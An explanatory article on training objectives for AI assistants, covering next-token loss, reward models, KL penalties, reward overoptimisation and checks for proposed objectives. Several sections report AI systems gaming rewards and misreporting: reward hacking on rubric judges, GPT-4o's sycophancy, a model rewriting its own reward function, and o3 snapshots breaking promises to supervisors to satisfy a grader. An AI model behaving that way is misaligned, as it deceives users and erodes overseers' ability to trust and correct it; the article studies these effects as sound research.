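# Training objectives for AI assistants other than next-token prediction and reward models

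## What the two standard objectives optimise

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, trained to answer people usefully. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise or lower a chosen quantity, called the training objective. Two objectives account for much of how today's assistants behave. The first is next-token prediction, which trains the model to give high probability to each next piece of text in a large collection of documents. The second is a score from a reward model, a separate network trained on human or AI judgements of which answers are better.

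Researchers have proposed many training objectives besides next-token prediction and reward models. Some want the model to satisfy stated constraints, or to settle for a good enough answer instead of the best-scoring one. Others want to keep change small, or to increase what the user is able to do. Researchers expect each alternative to have some advantage over the standard pair, and assessing that advantage requires knowing fairly precisely what the standard pair optimises.

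### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far, and generates a response by sampling one token at a time. In reinforcement learning, a rule that gives each possible action a probability is called a policy, so the model is a policy. For an assistant, the action is usually the whole response y to a prompt x. The response's probability, π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

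The usual loss for next-token prediction is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over tokens. Suppose a training document contains "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius". After "Water boils at", the model gives "100" a probability of 0.5, then "degrees" 0.8, then "Celsius" 0.9. With natural logarithms, the three losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, and their average is 0.34. Raising the first probability to 0.9 would reduce the average to 0.14. The loss on this text doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among other tokens, so putting the other 0.5 on "212", the start of a correct answer in Fahrenheit, gives the same loss as putting it on "banana".

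Over many documents the loss has a floor. Imagine a question that 60% of the relevant texts answer correctly, while 40% repeat a common mistake. The lowest possible average loss is 0.67, and the model that reaches it gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the mistake 0.4. A model that gives the right answer 0.9 has a loss of 0.98, although most users would rather have that one. The difference of 0.31 is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the data and the model. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

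KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

which is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. The order matters: swapping the two distributions in the example gives 0.23. The general relation, which Lambert (2026) derives in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training after the prediction stage, is that cross-entropy equals a constant that depends only on the data plus the KL divergence from the data to the model. Pushing the loss down therefore means matching the data and nothing else.

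The first complaint against the standard objectives follows directly. Prediction copies whatever the data contains, mistakes included, about as often as the data contains it. (Whether it also limits what a model can become able to do is a separate dispute.)

Pretraining, the long first stage of training on web text and other documents, produces a model that continues text even when a user wants an answer. Lambert gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has only been pretrained. It names George W. Bush, then continues with fragments about an executive order, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers address this with supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-token training on chosen prompts and good responses. The model is still learning to copy text, but now it copies those responses. The loss function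 is the same, except that developers normally leave out the prompt's tokens so that the model does not learn to predict users' questions.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

For many requests, people can pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write the best one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from such choices. Annotators mark which of two responses to a prompt they prefer, and developers fit a reward model to a large set of these preferences.

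The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r and that the chance of one beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give even odds, a one-point lead gives a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives 88%. To build the reward model, developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and minimise −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) over the comparisons. This is cross-entropy again, with the annotators' choices as the target. The reward model therefore learns to predict the annotators' judgements, including their quirks. A single score means nothing by itself, because adding ten to every score would leave the predicted choices unchanged.

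### Reward minus a penalty for moving away

In the last stage the assistant writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the assistant from before this stage:

maximise over π:  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

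Here E is the average over prompts and the assistant's own responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) instead maximises the average reward subject to a KL divergence of at most K. Lowering K has the same effect as raising β.

The best possible policy under this objective has an exact formula, and the derivation takes only a few steps. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into minimising the average of log( π / π_ref ) − r/β. The reward term can move inside the logarithm as exp(r/β). Dividing by a constant Z(x), chosen so that the probabilities sum to one, makes the reweighted reference model a proper distribution. What remains is the KL divergence between π and that distribution, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are equal, so

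π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The optimum is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by β. A response to which the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. For other responses, small differences in reward can have a large effect. At β = 0.1, a reward one point higher multiplies a response's odds relative to another by about 22,000. Real training runs only approach this optimum because they take a limited number of steps on sampled responses.

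The two standard objectives minimise divergences in opposite directions. Fine-tuning minimises the divergence from the data to the model, which penalises the model for missing anything in the data. Lambert shows that penalised reinforcement learning minimises the divergence from the model to the target, π_opt. This penalises the model for writing things that are unlikely under π_opt, but much less for leaving good answers out.

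### What happens when training pushes on a proxy

The second complaint is that r is only a network's estimate of which answers annotators would prefer, while developers want answers that are good. Optimising r therefore finds answers that score highly without being good. This is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measured proxy in ways its designers did not want.

A small case in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the mechanism visible. A prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model ranks the first above the second, correctly, but overrates the rare third response and puts it on top. Rewards of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64 fit that description, and with them the formula for the optimum gives these figures:

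| Policy | Probability of the third response | Average reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Optimum at β = 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Moderate optimisation helps because the reward model is accurate on common responses. Weakening the penalty further keeps raising the reward but ruins the answers. The bottom row is the exact solution to the stated problem, so the bad answers do not come from a fault in the training algorithm.

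Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the humans and called its score "gold". It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

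best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)  reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-n the peak comes at d = a/2b, and everything past it is loss. The best-of-n formula passed a real test: the researchers fixed it on data up to n = 1,000 and it still held at n = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. At any given KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score was the same with the KL penalty as without it, so the penalty did no more than stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, which makes KL divergence a poor measure for comparing training methods.

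Simple noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the true score. Gao and colleagues calculate that if the proxy were the true score plus independent, normally distributed error, the true score would keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy. A decline requires worse errors, such as large ones on unusual responses that training then makes more common, like the third response in the table.

More data helps surprisingly slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the set-up in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score achievable with each proxy grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That quantity increases by only about 40% over the five-hundredfold range they tested. They recommend letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the dataset size. The slow growth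 is better established than its exact form, since a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well. They also selected and reweighted sampled responses without training a policy.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of the full rise and fall in a recent training run. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on medical questions. The reward came from a cheap AI judge that checked each answer against a written list of criteria, and this proxy took the place of a Bradley-Terry network. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another company graded the model on a separate medical benchmark. Its score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. On a science benchmark, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600. The stronger judge is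 also fallible, but a constant bias would shift all its scores equally, so it could not explain the rise and fall. Dropping a random part of the rubric at each training step reduced the science decline to between 16 and 18 points.

A better judge reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. With a weak judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with a strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. Even when the strong judge was used for training, judges who saw no rubric preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and concise, because the rubrics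 mostly rewarded answers for what they included.

Two incidents at OpenAI show the problem in deployed products. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Offline tests and user trials had looked good, and the company launched the update even though some expert testers had felt that something was off.

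OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the second incident, in which a model increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. It traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. The habit spread to conversations without that personality. Some of the model's own outputs had also gone into later fine-tuning data, and GPT-5.5 had begun training on such data before anyone found the cause. The two complaints compound each other here, because a faulty reward produced the habit and prediction then copied it.

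### Where practice stands in late 2026

The three-stage recipe of supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning became standard with InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Later recipes kept these components but changed how much they used each one. According to Lambert, the biggest addition is reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as a unit test or a known answer to a mathematics problem. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used it in a small final stage in 2024. DeepSeek's R1 then made it the main part of training for reasoning.

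Several open-weight developers have since started training separate specialist models, mostly by reinforcement learning, and then combining their skills in one assistant by distillation. In this step, the assistant writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists on them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten. Practice varies widely, and the developers of the leading closed models do not publish their full training methods. Developers still use preference-based reward models for style, helpfulness and other qualities that cannot be checked automatically.

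## How to check that a proposed objective is coherent

Next-token prediction and penalised reward are formulas that a program can evaluate on a batch of text. Many proposed replacements start as sentences, such as "the assistant should stay true to its values" or "answers should be good enough". Five questions help establish whether such a sentence defines something that training can optimise. The order matters because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

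### 1. What does the score apply to, and who computes it?

A score can apply to a token, a response, a conversation, the model's weights, or the state of the world after the user has acted on the advice, and the choice changes which behaviour scores best. Suppose an objective penalises the share of harmful sentences in an answer. A ten-sentence answer with one harmful sentence has a penalty of 0.1. Adding ninety harmless sentences cuts the penalty to 0.01, though the harm is the same. Counting harmful answers instead would remove the incentive to pad, but an answer with one harmful sentence would then get the same penalty as an answer with ten.

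Some aims can't be checked from a single answer. For example, "half of the invented characters should be women" describes how often the model does something, so a program has to estimate it from many samples. Aims about an answer's effects in the world are harder to check, because nobody can observe during training whether advice about a job interview got someone the job. Developers then need a simulated user or a prediction of the outcome, and that substitute becomes part of the objective.

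The information available to the scorer matters as much as the scorer's accuracy. Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, which discusses a hypothetical brain-like AI, distinguishes rewards that depend only on outward behaviour from rewards that also depend on what the system is thinking. If the reward depends only on behaviour, the system loses no reward for breaking a rule unnoticed, and training can teach it that doing so is advantageous. Byrnes thinks that rewards on thoughts are necessary but far from sufficient. They also require someone to read the thoughts. An objective that compares an assistant's statements with its beliefs is therefore incomplete until it specifies how to measure those beliefs.

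### 2. Is there a trivial optimum?

A trivial optimum is a useless solution that scores perfectly. The quickest way to find one is to score, by hand, policies that require little or no learning, such as giving an empty reply, refusing, giving the same reply to every prompt, or leaving the model as it was before training. An assistant trained only to make as few false statements as possible does best by saying nothing. If the objective is only to minimise drift, the unchanged model scores perfectly. A network trained to predict its own internal representations can succeed by making them all identical.

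The best-known case is the dark-room problem in neuroscience. According to Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things perceive and act in ways that keep their surprise low. Surprise here means −log p, where p is the probability that the organism's internal model gives to what it senses. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, objects that an agent with this aim should stay in a dark room forever, because nothing unexpected happens there.

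Defenders of the principle reply that the objection misunderstands "surprise". *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how much an agent's sensations vary from how surprising they are under the agent's own model, which includes innate expectations such as not being dehydrated. Suppose an agent's model gives a probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.01 to sitting hungry in the dark. In the dark room its sensations never vary, but each one has a surprise of 4.6, compared with 0.11 for being fed, so the agent leaves. As *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* puts it, people do not expect to spend long periods in the dark, although a bat might.

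The reply works, but it builds the agent's preferences into its expectations. The aim is now to bring about what a particular model predicts, and evolution or a designer has to supply that model. The same paper on joint systems shows that the minimum depends on the choice of model. Without built-in preferences, minimising free energy amounts to forming an accurate picture of the world, while with them it also means obtaining the preferred sensations. The trivial optimum returns if training keeps fitting the expectations to whatever the agent observes, because an agent that stays in the dark long enough will come to expect darkness. So a proposal to minimise surprise or uncertainty has to state which expectations stay fixed and where they come from.

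### 3. Can the requirements conflict?

Most proposals combine several requirements, so they need a rule for cases where those requirements conflict. For example, "answer the user's question" and "never state a dose of a prescription drug" conflict when a user asks for a dose.

If a proposal combines its requirements in a weighted sum, a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh a violation of another requirement. If it instead ranks safety strictly above helpfulness and scores safety as a decimal number, a difference in the sixth decimal place outweighs any gain in helpfulness, so helpfulness almost never has an effect. Hard limits avoid both problems but may leave no permitted answer, so the proposal needs a fallback, such as a refusal, that also satisfies the limits. For each pair of requirements, it helps to write a prompt where the two conflict and work out by hand which answer the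 objective prefers.

### 4. Does the objective contain a hidden reward model?

A program can check "at most 100 words" by counting, but checking "never defamatory" requires learned judgement. In practice, developers train a classifier on examples labelled by people or an AI, and its output c(x, y) estimates the probability that response y to prompt x is acceptable. Maximising helpfulness plus log c(x, y) is reward maximisation with a learned reward, even if the proposal calls it something else. With a hard limit such as c(x, y) ≥ 0.99, training can still favour harmful responses that the classifier wrongly passes.

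Less obvious examples of hidden reward models include a network that measures how similar two texts are, a simulated user, and an AI judge with a written list of criteria. An objective with a hidden reward model can still be coherent, but the evidence on reward hacking applies to it in full, including the rise and fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Anyone who proposes an objective without reward models should therefore list every learned part of it and the data each part learned from.

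### 5. Does the training step improve the stated quantity?

A formula on paper and the update in the code can differ. For a reward r, the basic result behind reinforcement learning on language models is

∇ E[ r(x, y) ] = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The left side is the direction that raises the average reward fastest. The right side is something developers can estimate: sample responses, score them, and make each one more or less likely in proportion to its score. The equation holds if the samples come from the current model. If developers reuse responses from an older version without correcting for the difference, the update follows some other quantity. If the score itself depends on the weights, as a measure of the model's internal states would, the gradient has a second term, E[ ∇r ], and code that leaves it out optimises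 something else.

Designers also use stand-ins when they can't compute the real aim during training. The stated objective might be that a student still understands a topic a week later, while the training update uses an AI judge's rating of how clear the explanation was. The rating may be a sensible choice, but it is then the actual training objective.

Most of these mismatches can be found with a toy problem that has one prompt and three allowed responses. The problem is small enough to calculate the stated objective exactly, run the proposed training step, and check whether the objective improves.

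### The Mobius proposal

Judan (2025), of a project called Mobius Systems, proposes to constrain training with a "Mobius Integrity Index" because RLHF, on this account, shapes only behaviour and not what a model internally optimises for. The index is a number between 0 and 1:

MII = f(I, A, C)

I stands for the coherence of the model's stated goals, A for how well its actions match its declared intent, and C for whether it predicts the consequences of its actions and whether those consequences fit its purpose. The index would determine whether a training step goes ahead. Judan predicts that drift across repeated cycles will stay below 2% if the index stays at 0.95 or higher, and will be 15–20% otherwise, and invites others to test this.

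The proposal does not specify f or how to measure its three inputs, so most of the five questions have no answer yet. Several AI agents would score each decision, and RLHF would approximate the index at first, so the index would begin as a learned reward model. A model that declares modest intentions and then does nothing may be a trivial optimum, since its goals, actions and predictions all agree. Judan describes the index as both a gradient and a gate, but a gradient changes the direction of each update, while a gate only accepts or rejects updates whose direction comes from another loss.

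To make the idea testable, Judan would have to supply the function f, the other loss if there is one, a way to measure each of I, A and C, and a definition of drift that names its starting point. The test would compare runs with and without the gate. It would also have to measure what the model learned, because a gate that blocked every update would bring drift to zero while preventing any learning.

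### Which aims a reward can express

An objective can pass all five checks and still be equivalent to maximising a reward. Some researchers expect this of every sensible objective. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. If this is true without qualification, any proposed alternative to reward is just a reward written in a different form.

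A policy that always takes the same action in the same situation can always be expressed as a reward. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that it is enough to give +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. This is little help to a designer who doesn't already know the right policy, and it doesn't distinguish worse failures from milder ones.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies three ways to describe a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of events. A Markov reward depends on the current situation and action but not on what happened before. The paper proves that, for each kind of description, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where it is acceptable to go always left, always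 right, always up or always down, but not to mix directions.

The same difficulty arises with an assistant that answers two prompts in separate conversations. The developers accept British spelling in both answers or American spelling in both, but not one of each. Let b₁ and a₁ be the rewards for British and American spelling on the first prompt, and b₂ and a₂ those on the second.

| Policy | Total reward | Acceptable? |
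|---|---|---|
| British, British | b₁ + b₂ | yes |
| American, American | a₁ + a₂ | yes |
| British, American | b₁ + a₂ | no |
| American, British | a₁ + b₂ | no |

The two acceptable totals add up to the same number as the two unacceptable ones, so no choice of the four rewards can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. The developers can get consistency by rewarding British spelling, but that is a narrower aim. Alternatively, they can score the two answers together.

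Abel and colleagues found such cases in nearly every setting they tried. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and some of the sets had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It looks for rewards under which the acceptable policies beat every policy that differs from them in one action. Nobody could run it over all the responses of a language model, but it can be used on a toy version of a proposal.

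Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what the hypothesis assumes. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions. A Markov reward, together with a rule for discounting the future, represents these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. A computer-checked version of the proof exists. Four of the axioms are the classical conditions of expected-utility theory:

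- Completeness: of any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four axioms guarantee a reward that may depend on the whole history. The fifth axiom makes the reward Markov. Roughly, putting the same step before two futures may shrink the difference between them by a factor that depends on the step, but must not reverse which one is better. The spelling example breaks this axiom because an American second answer is better after an American first answer but worse after a British one.

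Limits on averages violate independence. Bowling and colleagues show this with a small abstract environment, and the same is true of an assistant with a cap on average harm. Suppose the assistant must be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm at or below 0.10. Policies A and B handle difficult prompts, and C is a stock reply to small talk.

| Policy | Average helpfulness | Average harm | Within the cap? |
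|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 5 | 0.05 | yes |
| B alone | 9 | 0.15 | no |
| Half A, half C | 3 | 0.025 | yes |
| Half B, half C | 5 | 0.075 | yes |

Suppose an objective maximizes average helpfulness subject to a cap on average harm. Policy A meets the cap, while policy B is more helpful but exceeds it, so the objective ranks A higher. If small talk, which both policies handle identically, then grows to half the traffic, both meet the cap and B ranks higher. No fixed score for each response can reproduce this reversal, because the small talk adds the same amount to both policies' average scores. A penalty on harm can often lead to the same policy as the cap for a given mix of prompts, but its weight has to change when the mix does.

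Other aims fail for other reasons. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a scalar reward cannot represent goals whose parts are incomparable or have no common measure, as some philosophers think is true of justice and mercy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines multi-objective aims, risk-sensitive aims, and "modal" aims, which concern what could happen as well as what does.

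These results matter less for assistants than they may seem to, because a reward model takes the whole prompt and response as input and can score nearly any property visible within one answer. The limits affect aims that span separate answers, such as consistency between users, variety in a model's output or a cap on average harm. A claim that no reward could express some aim is therefore incomplete without a description of what the reward may depend on.

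### The objective and the goal the model acquires

A coherent objective determines which updates training makes, but it doesn't by itself determine what the trained model pursues. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people routinely confuse the two. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Turner denies that reinforcement learning generally produces such agents, though a later note limits this claim to policy-gradient methods, which most RLHF uses.

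The argument is that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The strengthened computations are probably about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns how the button works, nothing in its history has strengthened a habit of acting to get the button pressed. Training does select for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward, so this selection alone doesn't show that a model will pursue reward. If the rewarded goal is always the only red object, training favours seeking red objects too. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly want other things.

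*When is reward ever the optimization target* relays an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This is most plausible for systems that plan by searching for actions with high predicted reward. Another objection is that pretraining on web text teaches a language model what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning may then strengthen the model's thoughts about reward. Turner concedes this in a follow-up, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, and now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022. Turner still maintains that hard-coding the answers to unit tests is different from valuing the reward signal itself. In an Anthropic experiment that Turner cites, a model that could rewrite its own reward function did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.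 A commenter on the post questions whether the distinction matters much in practice, since a deployed assistant usually has no reward signal to overwrite.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) ask which motivations would lead to behaviour that training reinforces. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. A motive to seek reward would lead to exactly the behaviour that is reinforced. So would a long-term goal of the model's own, if the model sees high reward as the way to keep its influence, and so would a collection of narrower habits. The motive the developers intended may fit less well, because a model that cares only about correct code will fail a faulty test and lose reward. They add that training never optimises behaviour completely, so habits from pretraining also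 affect which motive emerges.

Behaviour on ordinary training tasks cannot distinguish these motives, because they lead to the same actions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish them. The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

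They applied this to snapshots from the reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations with harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the models also followed the grader's preference more often as training went on. Their response to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The trend's strength varied between evaluations, and the results cover only coding and closely related tasks.

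This is strong evidence against the assumption that a model trained on a proxy will learn the intended task, but it does not refute Turner's claim as stated. Højmark and colleagues measure how far beliefs about the grader change behaviour, and those beliefs could change a model's behaviour even if it does not prefer reward to a completed task. They also do not distinguish valuing approval for itself from using it for some other end.

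This problem can also arise without a reward model. Training on a constraint classifier could produce a model that follows the constraint or one that aims for the classifier's approval, and both would have the same training loss wherever the classifier is correct. Tests of a new objective therefore need cases where the behavior that scores well is not the intended behavior. Ideally, some cases should also vary what the model believes about how it will be scored.

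## Predicting something other than the next token

A model trained to predict the next token copies the mistakes in its data. Critics also argue that this training limits what the model can learn to do.

### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued since 2023 that errors compound when a model writes one token at a time. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, that these chances are independent, and that no later token can repair the damage. A response of n tokens is then correct with probability

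(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of an answer with no errors is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun favours systems that predict in an internal representation and search for answers with a low score from a learned energy function.

The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are doubtful. Most of the risk in a long answer comes from a few tokens, and a model that writes out its reasoning can go back and correct a mistake. The argument does point to a real mismatch between training and use. During training the model is always given the correct preceding text (teacher forcing), whereas in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes.

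### A task that models fail to learn

Teacher forcing can also stop a model from learning a task. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, showed this with a simple path-finding problem. Several arms, each a chain of numbered nodes, lead out from a start node. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and names the start and the goal, which is the end of one arm. The model has to write the path between them.

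Suppose the arms are S→7→3→9 and S→4→8→2, and the goal is 2, so the correct path is S, 4, 8, 2. Only the first step is hard, because choosing between 7 and 4 requires tracing the arm back from the goal. After that, each node has one outgoing connection, so the model can look up the next node without knowing the goal. Teacher forcing gives the model the correct 4 during training, so it can predict 8 and 2 by lookup alone.

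A model that has learned this shortcut has almost no loss on the later nodes, so it learns nothing more from them. It still has to learn the first step, but only from that one token and all at once, because it no longer gets any training signal for the intermediate steps of tracing backwards. With two arms, it ends up giving each a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 on the first step. When Bachmann and Nagarajan started trained models down an arm, the models followed it regardless of the goal, which confirmed that they had learned the shortcut.

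Bachmann and Nagarajan tried a fine-tuned GPT-2, a smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that none beat chance, even with two arms and paths of length five. As a check, Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the earlier part of the answer during training, which made the lookup impossible. This let some models learn the task, though not consistently.

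A model that solved the problem would have zero loss on the first step, so the next-token objective already favors it over a model that guesses. Training fails to find that model, but changing the data might fix the failure without changing the objective.

Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Looking beyond the next token*. In some training examples, they copied a later stretch of the path and inserted it between two markers before the first step. They kept the ordinary next-token loss, except that they did not train the model to predict the opening marker. With 20 arms of length five, accuracy rose from 0.05 to 1.00, even when the model wrote the path directly, without an inserted stretch. With two arms of length ten, direct answers stayed at chance, but accuracy reached 0.91 when the model first wrote its own subgoal. So the order of the training text matters a great deal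 here. A model that may reason before answering can avoid the difficulty in a similar way, because writing an arm backwards from the goal takes only lookups.

### What minimising next-token loss guarantees

Small prediction errors accumulate in one sense. If a model's average loss per token is δ above the lowest possible value, its KL divergence from the data over a document of n tokens is nδ, so an excess of 0.001 per token adds up to 1 over a thousand tokens. But most faults that a reader would notice lie within a shorter stretch of text, where the divergence depends on the length of that stretch rather than the length of the document.

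Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, consider tests that look at a real opening followed by k more tokens and return yes or no. A test might check grammar or the steps of a calculation. Its advantage is the difference between how often it flags the model's continuations and how often it flags the real ones, averaged over positions in real documents. For any such test,

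advantage ≤ √( k·δ / 2 )

With δ = 0.001 and k = 20, the limit is 0.1. If the test flags 5% of real continuations, it flags at most 15% of the model's.

This bound is of limited use because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on natural text. The main theorem avoids this problem by comparing a trained network with a slightly larger one. If the larger network's loss is lower by less than ε²/4k, then no test up to a given size has an advantage above ε against the smaller network. For ε = 0.1 and k = 100, the two losses must be within 0.000025 of each other. If the starting size is drawn at random from a large enough range, two networks are enough with a probability of at least 0.9.

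The proof shows how a test that distinguishes the model's text from real text can be used to improve the model. If a test has advantage α, multiplying the probability of each continuation it flags by exp(−α) and then rescaling cuts the average loss by at least α²/4k. A somewhat larger network can contain the test and apply this correction. So if the larger network hardly improves on the smaller one, no such test can exist, and developers can conclude this without knowing what the tests are.

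The theorem depends on four conditions:

- The model is a recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. Most current assistants are transformers.
- Training finds the lowest loss that a network of the given size can reach. Gradient descent offers no such guarantee.
- The tests are recurrent networks too, with bounded size and running time, and they look at k tokens after a real opening. They don't cover what happens after thousands of tokens of the model's own text.
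- The model may take a very long time to run. Its size grows only polynomially with k, but the bound on its running time grows exponentially.

Factoring shows why the running time matters. Someone can pick two large primes, multiply them, and write a document that gives the product first and the factors second. A small program can check the factors by multiplying them, but a model predicting the next token has to find them from the product. Cao and Vempala show that next-token models will fail at this once the numbers are large enough, assuming that factoring is as hard as most people think. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows enough time to find the factors by brute force.

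The result is a fairly strong answer to LeCun. Training on single tokens can produce text that stays coherent over long stretches, and the guarantee does not weaken as documents get longer. The result doesn't answer Bachmann and Nagarajan, because it assumes that training finds the minimum, and their models never reached it.

Matching the data isn't always enough to act well. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) studies a player who predicts an opponent's next move and plays the best reply. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who can work out the prediction can also work out the reply and beat it every round, however well the predictor fits past games. If the predictor can see the whole game, a tiny change to it and some randomness in the replies fix this. If it sees only a limited window of recent moves, in some cases no small change is enough.

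### Several tokens at once

The proposed replacements differ in what the model has to predict, and several are additions to next-token loss that leave it in place.

| Proposal | What the model predicts | Is next-token loss still a term? |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | The next few tokens together | Usually, but not in the self-distilled version |
| Word groups | Any word that counts as the same concept | In altered form |
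| Next implicit token prediction | The network's own early representation of the next token | Yes |
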